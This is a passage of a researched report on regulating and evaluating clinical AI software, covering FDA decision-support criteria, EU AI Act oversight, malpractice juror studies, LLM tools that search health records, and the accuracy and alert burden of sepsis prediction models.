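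### The four US criteria

Congress created an exemption for some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January, explains how the agency applies it. Software is exempt only if its intended use meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
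2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or offers recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA interprets the exemption's ban on image analysis broadly. The ban covers skin photographs, digital pathology slides, and pictures taken for non-medical purposes if the software analyses them for a medical one. A program that only measures a nodule is still a device. A program that marks a region, leaving the radiologist free to ignore the mark, is decision support in the ordinary sense, but it can't qualify for the exemption.

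Health records can contain signals too. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA also treats hourly pulse and oxygen measurements stored in a record as a pattern. Yet a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can be exempt. The agency acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements, so some developers will have to guess whether their data count as medical information or a pattern.

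### The same finding as image and as text

When a radiologist writes "12 mm nodule" in the 62-year-old woman's report, the nodule becomes medical information. Software that finds the nodule on the radiograph is a device, but software that uses the sentence in the report to list follow-up options could be exempt. In a similar FDA example, a program uses a radiologist's report of low bone density and small fractures to list possible next steps.

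Other examples in the guidance come in pairs, where a small change to a program brings it under the FDA's active oversight.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates the program as a device |
|---|---|
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and recommends a specific diagnosis | Also analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
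| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |

Under the first pair, two drafting tools could produce the same paragraph and only one would need FDA review. The practical reason is that a radiologist can check a summary against the findings in a few seconds, but has to read the image again to check findings that software took from it.

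### Single recommendations

The programs in the left-hand column benefit from a change the FDA made in 2026. The law firm Cooley says in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the FDA's 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one option. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It also accepts some risk scores, such as the one for long-term cardiovascular risk.

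Under the guidance, software that gives a single, specific diagnosis or treatment instruction fails the criterion on recommendations. It is therefore legally a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against it. Cooley describes software with a single recommendation as potentially "non-device", which goes further than the guidance does. The FDA could start enforcing the rules by revising its guidance, whereas removing the exemption for non-device software would take an act of Congress.

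The new policy also depends on somebody judging that there is only one reasonable option. In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists possible diagnoses but may show just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the program wrongly rules out an alternative, the clinician has to think of it unprompted, much as a radiologist has to find a nodule that the software left unmarked.

### Independent review and urgent decisions

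To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it works and how well it did in tests. The output should also show the clinician any missing or unexpected patient data.

Two examples show how much this matters for software that works from records. One program lists treatments for kidney failure. It names the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match them and points out missing information, so it can be exempt. Another uses the written mammogram report and the rest of the record to suggest follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but the clinician can't tell which information it used, whether the test cases were separate from the training cases, or what most influenced the recommendation. The FDA regulates it as a device even though it doesn't analyse images and the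 decision isn't urgent.

The guidance permits machine learning, but a program that applies a published guideline can meet this criterion much more easily than one that has learned its own rules from thousands of patients.

Software for urgent decisions counts as a device because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. This includes an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, even if it uses only medical information from the record. It also includes a program that uses a radiologist's written findings to indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a larger centre. In its examples, the FDA regulates a prediction for the next 24 hours but does not intend to regulate one for the 90 days after a lung transplant, which leaves a wide gap between the two.

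The FDA reasons that automation bias increases under time pressure. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the agency cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. Newer medical evidence of automation bias doesn't support a neat division between urgent and other decisions. Taib's readers were interpreting screening mammograms, which is not emergency work, but they found far fewer of the cancers the software had missed when they used it than when they read unaided. The FDA's criterion establishes that a clinician could check the advice, but the exemption doesn't require the maker to show that clinicians actually do.

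### The petition to skip premarket review

Most radiology software needs 510(k) clearance before it can be sold. In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the FDA to waive this requirement for certain products from companies that already had a clearance. The petition covered software for detection (CADe), diagnosis (CADx), both (CADe/x), and triage (CADt). Under the proposal, a company with clearance for a detection program could have sold a diagnostic one without a new review, although triage products would have required an earlier triage clearance. In return, companies would have had to monitor performance after sale and supply only sites that trained their users.

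Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that US patients are missing out on software already in routine use elsewhere. It says AI's share of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States is around 1%, and cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. The company has its own interest in tools that check for more than 100 findings at once, which are hard to get through a review process that requires evidence for each use.

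The FDA refused the petition for a 510(k) exemption on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The agency's main objection was that one clearance doesn't show that a company can develop the next product properly. Testing a program that finds lesions is different from testing one that scores a lesion the reader has already selected, and each disease needs its own data and reference standard. The petition also gave the FDA no way to evaluate each company's monitoring plan.

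Over several years, the FDA put every 510(k) application under one CAD product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had a CAD authorisation. To the FDA, this shows that experienced companies still make mistakes that a review catches, while to Harrison.ai it suggests that the evidence requirements are unreasonable. The figure alone isn't enough to settle the disagreement. It would help to know how often the hold led a company to fix a flaw that could have harmed patients, and how often the company only supplied more paperwork.

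The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice software changes that affected safety. The FDA rejected this. A radiologist who sees a mark on a screening mammogram often can't tell whether it is a true or false positive without a biopsy, and a misdiagnosis may do harm before the correct answer is known. In the experiments on wrong advice, readers were likewise a weak check on software errors.

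The American College of Radiology (2026) shared several of the FDA's concerns but did not oppose an exemption outright. Its members feared that responsibility for checking the software would pass to hospitals and practices, which receive no dedicated payment for that work. Small practices would mostly have to trust the manufacturer. The public would also lose the 510(k) summaries, the main public source of information on how the products perform.

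The college set out ten recommendations in case the FDA granted the petition. They included participation in an independent national registry and a requirement for earlier experience with the same type of product and scan, so that a clearance for chest radiographs, for example, would not count towards a program for chest CT. The college also doubted that the FDA's existing database of incident reports would reveal a decline in performance, because radiologists who disagree with software rarely report it and simply write their own conclusion.

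The college was closer to Harrison.ai on one point. It suggested that the FDA could rely more on tests of the software by itself, and less on studies of readers using it, if only people qualified to read images independently could use the exempted products. Harrison.ai wants this for ordinary applications too, because reader studies are slow and expensive. But tests of the software by itself can't establish whether it helps radiologists. Early mammography software found many cancers in laboratory tests but did not improve radiologists' results in practice.

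The FDA suggested that companies instead use predetermined change control plans, which let a company describe future updates in advance and then make them without a new application each time. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said that the plans, as the FDA now administers them, don't ease the requirements for comprehensive tools.

### Device rules and human oversight in the EU

In the European Union, most AI-enabled medical devices need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. In *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the law firm Taylor Wessing counts both diagnostic imaging and clinical decision-support software among the products that usually need this assessment. Software that works from text instead of images is therefore not generally exempt.

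The need for a notified body also makes the device a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, which adds requirements to those of the medical-device rules. One, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is that makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The maker must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

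Awareness is a modest goal because it may not prevent errors. The three radiologists in Matsumoto's study knew how often the boxes were wrong, but two of them still raised more false alarms with the boxes. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many of a system's errors its overseers must catch.

The article also does not require a person to check every medical result. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for mammograms or radiographs, and says only that oversight should suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. This leaves room for autonomous reporting of the kind that Vara's certificate allows, if people can monitor and stop the system.

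The oversight duty does not yet apply to medical devices. For AI in regulated products, it starts on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The amending law of 8 July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the bodies that will assess compliance. It also lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

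Even the 2028 date may not matter much for medical devices, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed making the device rules their main framework and applying the AI Act to them only to a limited extent. Germany's TÜV association, which represents testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The European Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

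### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules the software

The device rules may allow a radiologist to reject a mark made by the software, but a court may still hold the radiologist liable for doing so. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 1,334 US adults acting as mock jurors. Each participant read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions software had flagged the abnormality, and in others the software had missed it too.

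The main figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells radiology software. When the radiologist missed the brain bleed, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable if the software had flagged it, compared with 50.0% if the software had also missed it. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that missing something AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

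This gives radiologists a reason to accept a flag they believe is wrong. In MASAI, radiologists did not recall most of the women in the top 1% for risk. If fear of a lawsuit had made them recall all of these women, the AI group would have had roughly 320 more recalls, an increase of nearly 30%, and most of the additional women recalled would not have had cancer. The jurors' leniency when the software had missed the abnormality could also do harm, because it lowers the legal risk for radiologists who don't look beyond the software's marks.

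The experiment covered only missed disease, so it can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false flag and put a healthy patient through a biopsy. Reading a short description is also very different from sitting through a trial, where jurors hear from each side's lawyers and expert witnesses and discuss the case before deciding.

When participants learned that half of the software's flags were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, about the same as when the software had missed it too. In practice, many programs would have an even higher share of false flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 chest radiographs, about two thirds of the flags were false, although the software's sensitivity and specificity were both 90%. A jury that heard only "90%" could easily think the radiologist had ignored near-certain evidence.

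Reading a scan before seeing the software's output may also affect how jurors judge a radiologist. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up experiment that randomised nearly 300 mock jurors to one of two accounts. In both, the radiologist missed a brain bleed that caused irreversible damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the software's output, nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first unaided and then again with the output. A hospital that wants its radiologists to feel free to overrule software therefore has a legal reason to pay for the extra reading time, even if the second reading doesn't make them more accurate.

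## Finding the relevant data in a health record

A radiologist who distrusts a region mark on the 62-year-old woman's chest radiograph can search the rest of the film in a minute or two. Her health record is too big for that. If it had 3,000 entries, reading them at ten seconds each would take over eight hours. Clinicians therefore read only a selection, whether or not they use software.

Suppose also that one entry is the report of a CT scan done six years ago after a car accident, and that it mentions a 12 mm nodule in the same part of the lung. A nodule that hasn't grown in six years is probably harmless, so finding that sentence could spare her a biopsy. Software can help by surfacing the report, which means selecting the items that matter for the task and showing them first.

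Which items in a health record are relevant depends on the clinician's task. *A Software System to Collect Expert Relevance Ratings of Medical Record Items* (Harvey, Krishnaraj and Alkasab, 2014) gives the example of a radiologist interpreting an MRI scan of the liver, who needs to know about abdominal problems and any history of cancer. A neurologist treating the same patient for Parkinson's disease needs different notes and test results. This differs from finding a lung nodule, which is there whatever the reason for the radiograph.

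### Asking experts what is relevant

Harvey and colleagues built a system for collecting experts' opinions on relevance. It divides a real patient's record into items, such as radiology reports, operation notes and laboratory results, and removes identifying details. Clinicians who regularly do a particular task then rate each item as irrelevant, unlikely to be relevant, probably relevant or certainly relevant. The first version was for radiologists interpreting an abdominal CT scan of a patient with abdominal pain.

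A companion paper, *Use of Expert Relevancy Ratings to Validate Task-Specific Search Strategies* (2014), proposes using these ratings to test search software. The software gains a point for including an item that an expert rated certainly relevant, or for leaving out an irrelevant one. It loses a point for doing the opposite. The two middle ratings count for half a point. The scaled total runs from −1 (complete disagreement with the experts) to +1 (complete agreement).

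This overall score can be very misleading. Suppose a record has 1,000 items, of which 20 are certainly relevant and 980 irrelevant. A search that returns nothing matches the experts' judgments on 980 items and differs on 20, so it scores 0.96. The paper therefore adds separate scores for relevant and irrelevant items. The empty search would get −1 for the relevant items and +1 for the irrelevant ones.

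Neither paper reports how well any search performed. Collecting the ratings is also slow, because an expert who spent ten seconds on each of 1,000 items would need nearly three hours for one patient and one task.

### Highlighting items in intensive care

The closest counterpart to a region mark is an orange box that software draws around an item in a health record. *Using machine learning to selectively highlight patient information* (King, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) describes the Learning EMR (electronic medical record), a University of Pittsburgh prototype designed for intensive care, where records grow especially fast. The paper cites an estimate of 1,348 new data points per patient per day in children's units.

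Eleven intensive-care physicians reviewed the records of 178 past patients with acute kidney failure or acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the physician first studied the record up to 8 a.m. on a given day. The physician then saw the next 24 hours of data and prepared to present the patient at the morning round, where the team decides on treatment. Finally, the physician ticked the items relevant to the presentation. An item was usually a whole series of measurements, such as all the patient's blood glucose results.

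The researchers trained a separate model for each type of item. The glucose model, for example, predicts whether a physician would tick glucose for a given patient. It uses data from across the record, including the patient's diagnosis, current drugs, and the latest, highest and lowest values of various tests. An abnormal result may make a tick more likely, but the model predicts the physician's interest rather than the abnormality.

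The records contained 865 types of item, but only 80 had enough data to train a model. The researchers kept the 25 best-performing models and tested them on 18 new patients, with 12 physicians. The physicians' ticks again served as the correct answers.

| | Share of highlighted items that were relevant (precision) | Share of relevant items found |
|---|---|---|
| The 25 types with a model | 52% | 77% |
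| All types of item | 52% | 43% |
| Same number of items highlighted at random | 15% | 14% |

On average, a patient had 109 items, and the software highlighted 15 of them. About eight of the 15 were relevant, a precision of 52%, and the software missed about ten other relevant items. Relevant items in a record are much more common than breast cancers in screening, so this precision is not directly comparable with that in the mammography example, where at most 9% of marks were true.

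A physician can't tell why an item isn't highlighted. The model may have predicted that physicians wouldn't want it, or there may be no model for that type of item, just as a nodule detector leaves a broken rib unmarked. The prototype never highlighted written notes, so it could not have flagged the old CT report in our example.

The researchers also tested what happened when physicians saw only the highlighted items. The physicians prepared and gave their presentations, then saw the full data and could revise what they had said. They made no revisions in 33 of 72 reviews. In the other 39, they rated their revisions as having no impact on care in six reviews, a minor impact in 20 and a major impact in 13.

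The paper summarises this as no or minor impact in about 82% of cases. This is the share of reviews (59 of 72), not of missed items, and one review could involve several missed items. In the other 18% of reviews, the physicians judged that the missing data would have made a major difference to the patient's care.

Highlights saved no time when the rest of the data stayed on the screen. Physicians took an average of 146 seconds to prepare with them and 140 seconds without them. They took 115 seconds when they saw only the highlighted items, although the evidence that this was faster than the ordinary display was weak. Showing only those items could also hide important data, and King and colleagues don't recommend it in practice. They warn that even highlights on a full display could cause automation bias.

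### Learning from where physicians look

Ticking boxes would add to clinicians' work, so a hospital couldn't collect many labels this way in routine care. In *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data*, King, Cooper and colleagues (2020) tried to get the labels from physicians' eye movements instead. An inexpensive eye tracker, sold for computer games, recorded where physicians looked while they prepared their presentations. The researchers labelled an item as relevant if a physician looked at it for at least 250 milliseconds.

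They had usable data for 134 of the 178 patients. For each of 68 types of item, they trained one model on ticks and another on eye movements, then tested both against physicians' ticks for new patients. The two sets of models performed similarly, which suggests that eye movements can replace many of the ticks, though it doesn't prove that the two sets are equally good.

A quarter of a second is a low threshold, because a physician may look at an item for that long, decide that it doesn't matter and move on. Eye tracking did label more items as relevant than the ticks did, though this doesn't seem to have harmed the models much.

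A more serious problem is that both methods teach the software physicians' habits. In radiology, a biopsy or an interval cancer can reveal what the reader missed, and developers can use it to correct the label. Nothing comparable reveals that a physician skipped an entry they should have read. If the physicians in a unit usually skip the pharmacist's notes, models trained on their behaviour will not highlight those notes. Physicians who rely on the highlights may then read the notes even less, and retraining the models on the new eye movements would strengthen the habit further.

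### How language models search and summarise a record

The Pittsburgh models were trained for one task and could highlight only structured data, such as test results and drug doses. A large language model can also process written notes, and a clinician can describe the task in a sentence. Two American university health systems, Duke and Stanford, have built such tools, which differ in how much of the record they give the model.

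Duke's tool, Scout, searches the record before it answers. A clinician types a question or an instruction about one patient. A language model plans the work and starts narrower searches of test results, medications, notes and reports. If the question is how a drug affected a blood test, for example, Scout first looks up when the patient was prescribed the drug, then searches for test results from the right period. The model writes its answer from the passages these searches return.

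Each claim in the answer has a citation. Clicking it opens a card with the original passage or test result, much as a box shows a radiologist which pixels to examine. The radiologist can check "12 mm nodule on CT, six years ago" against the old report in a few seconds, which is far easier than checking a 70% probability of cancer.

Stanford's tool, ChatEHR, loads the record for the clinician (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, 2026). The clinician chooses the types of data and the period to include, and the system puts everything that matches into the model's context window, the text the model can process at once. If the text doesn't fit, the system splits it and processes the parts in parallel. The maximum is 20 million tokens, or word fragments, per record (Shah Lab, *ChatEHR*).

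Scout's searches might not return the old CT report, in which case the model would write its answer without it. In ChatEHR, the model might receive the report but leave it out of the summary. With either tool, the clinician might choose a period too short to include the report.

Shorter search periods are attractive because they cost less. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median Scout task cost $1.51 when it covered the patient's whole history and $0.13 when it covered 30 days. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced the all-time option with a two-year one. Clinicians can still search further back, but they must enter the dates themselves. If a radiologist chose the two-year option for our patient, the answer would leave out the scan from six years ago, even if every citation in it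 was correct.

Both tools are widely used. Scout had 2,635 users between September 2025 and early August 2026. They used it for 80,465 tasks, about 40% of which were requests for a summary. ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users by July 2026. In its first months, diagnostic radiology was one of the two departments that used it most. At a European university hospital, 1,028 people used a similar assistant within five months, according to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025).

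Performance depends on the task here too. In Stanford's early pilots, two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, compared with one in eight summaries of nurses' shifts.

### Time saved in trials and in clinics

*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) tested Scout with 20 clinicians and other clinical staff from seven specialties. Each had a typical task from their own field, such as filling in a form for a meeting about cancer treatment, and completed it for ten patients, making 200 cases in all. They used Scout for five patients and only the ordinary record for the other five, in random order.

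The average time per patient fell from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes, or by 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31% to 44%). These times include waiting for answers, and the researchers had told participants to verify their work. Senior physicians scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which came from Scout. Completeness was 0.84 points higher with Scout, and accuracy and relevance were about the same.

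The completeness score suggests that a search tool can reduce omissions. But the tasks were structured, so the software had a form specifying what to look for, whereas a model asked to "summarise this patient's history" has to decide that itself. The trial was also small, and Scout's developers ran it.

The participants thought they had done slightly worse with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may feel more confident about information they looked up themselves.

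*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a different approach for patients admitted to hospital with heart failure. The software uses a list of what matters in that disease to extract information from the record, then summarizes that information. Physicians answered questions about real patients correctly 88.0% of the time with the summaries and 86.4% without them. They weren't significantly faster overall with the summaries. Physicians who used the summaries frequently were faster, but they may also have differed in other ways, such as how comfortable they were with the software.

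A trial at UCLA Health tested AI-generated chart summaries in everyday outpatient care. UCLA planned to randomise 284 clinicians to work for 90 days with or without a tool from Epic, a maker of health-record software, according to the trial registration, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that the tool generated 74,474 summaries and that clinicians interacted with only 14.2% of them. This share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third.

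The tool saved an average of 1.2 seconds per encounter. If there was one summary per encounter and the whole saving came from the summaries that clinicians used, the tool saved only about eight seconds per summary used. Among users, 57.1% had concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations.

Yet clinicians with the tool reported a task load 27.4 points lower on a 400-point scale, and slightly less burnout. Task load was the trial's main outcome. The clinicians knew whether they had the tool, so their expectations may explain some of this improvement. They may also have used the summaries mainly for their most complicated patients, where a summary could make the work less tiring without making it faster.

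Several differences between the trials could explain why Scout saved over three and a half minutes and Epic's tool about one second. The Scout researchers excluded participants who already knew the patients, whereas many outpatient clinicians see the same people for years. Scout's users also had a task that required searching, while Epic's tool produced summaries whether or not the clinician had a question. The one-second figure from UCLA is also an average over all encounters, including the many in which nobody used the summary.

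Estimates of savings should therefore be treated with caution. Shah and colleagues calculate that ChatEHR could save about $2.2 million a year in clinicians' time, but they assume that each query saves ten minutes, nearly three times the saving per patient in the Scout trial.

### What a citation can't show

Suppose the woman's record contains 20 facts that matter for her nodule, and a summary gives 15 of them, each with a correct citation. A radiologist who checks all 15 will find no errors. The radiologist would have to search the record to find the other five, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

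A radiologist can still see the parts of an image that the software leaves unmarked, but aided readers in Taib's mammography experiment often missed cancers there. Readers of a summary are worse off because they can't see the entries it leaves out.

A claim can be wrong even when the note it cites supports it. Gao and colleagues checked 187 claims that Scout had made about five patients and found that six lacked proper support. Two of these were true but poorly cited, which leaves four errors. One of the main causes was outdated information that a more recent note contradicted. A clinician who opened the citation for such a claim would find a note that agreed with it, and would discover the error only by reading the later note, which the answer didn't cite.

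Clinicians may also miss errors that they could have found. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports a 100-admission pilot in which software drafted summaries of hospital stays. Residents edited a smaller share of the software's drafts than of physician-written summaries, but senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the software's drafts. This suggests that better drafts do not explain the lower editing rate.

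Some errors are hard to recognise even with the source at hand. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary task in Scout found that Scout sometimes misinterpreted written descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistakes. Duke changed the instructions so that Scout copies medication information word for word and doesn't calculate doses.

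Knowing the patient makes omissions easier to notice. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that physicians who received daily drafts noted some omissions and inaccuracies, while invented content was rare. A physician who has treated someone for a week will probably notice if the summary leaves out the main complication, but a radiologist who has never met the patient has no memory of the case to check it against.

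### How to measure omissions

The most common automated test divides a summary into single claims and uses another language model to check each claim against the record. It doesn't count omissions, so a summary consisting of one true sentence would get a perfect score. Using this test on 719 ChatEHR summaries, Shah and colleagues found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 were invented and 1.60 contradicted the record.

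The test can also be too strict. When Gao and colleagues used a similar test on Scout, it flagged 17 of the 187 claims as unsupported, but 11 of the 17 were correct. If the same proportion applied to ChatEHR, it would actually make fewer than one unsupported claim per summary. This estimate is rough because the tools differ and the check covered only five patients.

To count omissions, reviewers have to know what the summary should have included, and for a single visit they can read all the notes. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) did this for 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. GPT-4, a 2023 model, left out clinically relevant information in 47% of its summaries, invented information in 42%, and gave inaccurate information in 10%. The reviewers rated most of the errors as having little potential for harm. Omissions were the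 most frequent problem, and a test for inaccuracies alone would have missed them. Newer models may leave out less.

Reviewers can't read a record of 3,000 entries in the same way, so they need a reference list. One option is to have two clinicians search the record independently. Suppose each finds 20 relevant entries, and 16 are on both lists. Each clinician has found 80% of the other's entries. If their searches are independent, each has probably found about 80% of all the relevant entries, which means there are about 25. Together they have found 24, so about one is still missing. If both clinicians tend to overlook the same kind of entry, as two mammogram readers can miss the same cancers, the true total will be higher.

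A count of missing items doesn't show how much they matter. To find out, researchers can show clinicians the rest of the record afterwards and ask whether they would change anything, as in the Pittsburgh study. They can also ask clinicians questions whose answers are in the record, as in the heart-failure study. A summary that leaves out something important should then lead to more wrong answers, provided that one of the questions covers it.

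Shah and colleagues quote a ChatEHR user whose team had tried almost 70 stains on a lymph node biopsy without identifying the type of cancer. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another hospital in the patient's record, which led the team to consult a specialist and reach a definite answer. If the tool had left that diagnosis out, the team might never have known about it.

Rare omissions of this kind are difficult to catch in small tests. Duke requires at least 30 test runs, evaluated for completeness as well as accuracy, before a saved Scout prompt can go to a group of about 6 to 20 users. If a prompt left out something vital for one patient in 20, there would be about a one-in-five chance that none of the 30 runs showed the problem. By August 2026, users had run 752 saved prompts, only two of which were approved for use across the health system.

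## Risk alerts and suggested diagnoses from record data

Some health-record software not only finds entries but also uses them to calculate a patient's risk of becoming seriously ill or to suggest a possible diagnosis. Hospitals use risk scores mainly for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and for deterioration, a general term for a patient getting dangerously worse.

Suppose the 62-year-old woman's nodule turns out to be cancer and surgeons remove part of her lung. On the second evening, her temperature is 38.6°C and her pulse is 115. Pain or the operation itself could explain both, but so could early sepsis, which doctors need to treat quickly.

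### From measurements to an alert

Epic, the health-record company, makes the best-studied sepsis model. In August 2025, 731 hospitals used the model's second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

The first version, from 2018, multiplies each item from the record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. Suppose a model of this type starts at −5, adds 0.7 for the woman's fever and adds 0.8 for her pulse. The total is −3.5, which the formula used for image classifiers converts to a probability of about 3%. A nurse who thinks the woman looks unwell then orders a lactate test, as clinicians often do when they suspect sepsis. If the model adds 1.2 for the order, the total rises to −2.3 and the probability to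 9%, even though the laboratory has no result yet and the nurse has learned nothing new.

The second version, from 2022, adds up the results of many small decision trees. One tree might check whether the pulse is above 110 and then whether the white cell count is high, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by earlier ones. The inputs include diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, procedures and drugs given, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (April 2026). The software calculates a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets. In the United States, such an alarm counts as a medical device.

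### Predicting what clinicians already suspect

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the first version of Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had defined the onset of sepsis as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on that definition learns to predict when clinicians will act and is not rewarded for detecting sepsis that they miss.

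Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. They calculated accuracy three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores included | Area under the curve | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Patients with sepsis who were flagged |
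|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of them came before the patient met the criteria. Before the first such order, an alert was almost uninformative, because about 5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients. Any model has less data early in a stay, which may explain part of the drop. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes.

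The second version does much better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, after each had tuned it on its own past patients. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the area was still 0.80 to 0.90. Clinicians' suspicion therefore explains much less of this version's accuracy.

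However, the test counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. This left out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, who are the patients an alert could help most. The alerts were also live, so a false alert could have prompted the culture and antibiotics that made the alert count as correct. Sepsis rates didn't change after the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests this effect was small.

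Health systems also needed different score thresholds to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 14 at one and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected, or raise far more alerts.

### Alert fatigue and the number of alerts per case

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts after too many false or unhelpful ones. In the 2021 study, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including those of 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, and missed the other 1,709. Clinicians therefore had to evaluate about eight flagged patients (6,971/843) to find one with sepsis.

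All but 183 of those 843 had received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to evaluate 38 flagged patients (6,971/183) to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, slightly better than the 9% of marks that were correct in the mammography example at the higher threshold. But a radiologist can dismiss a mark in seconds, while ruling out sepsis may require examining the patient at the bedside and waiting for a blood test.

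Both figures also count each patient once, although a patient can set off many alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model in two ways on 31,951 stays in the Boston area. When they used each patient's highest score, the area under the curve was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked each hour's score against whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, the area was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

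The first method favours the model in several ways. It ignores false alerts for patients who develop sepsis much later. Patients without sepsis also went home sooner, typically within five hours, which left less time for a false alert. Wong and colleagues' results for individual scores were better than Tuttle's, with an area under the curve of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis in the next 12 hours. Wong's hospitals had tuned the model, whereas Tuttle's used it as supplied. Even so, Wong's hospitals would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

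Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it first appears. Muting reduces interruptions, but in Tuttle's simulation an eight-hour mute lowered the area under the curve to 0.53. Many patients who later developed sepsis had set off an early alert, and muting then hid the alerts closer to the onset of sepsis.

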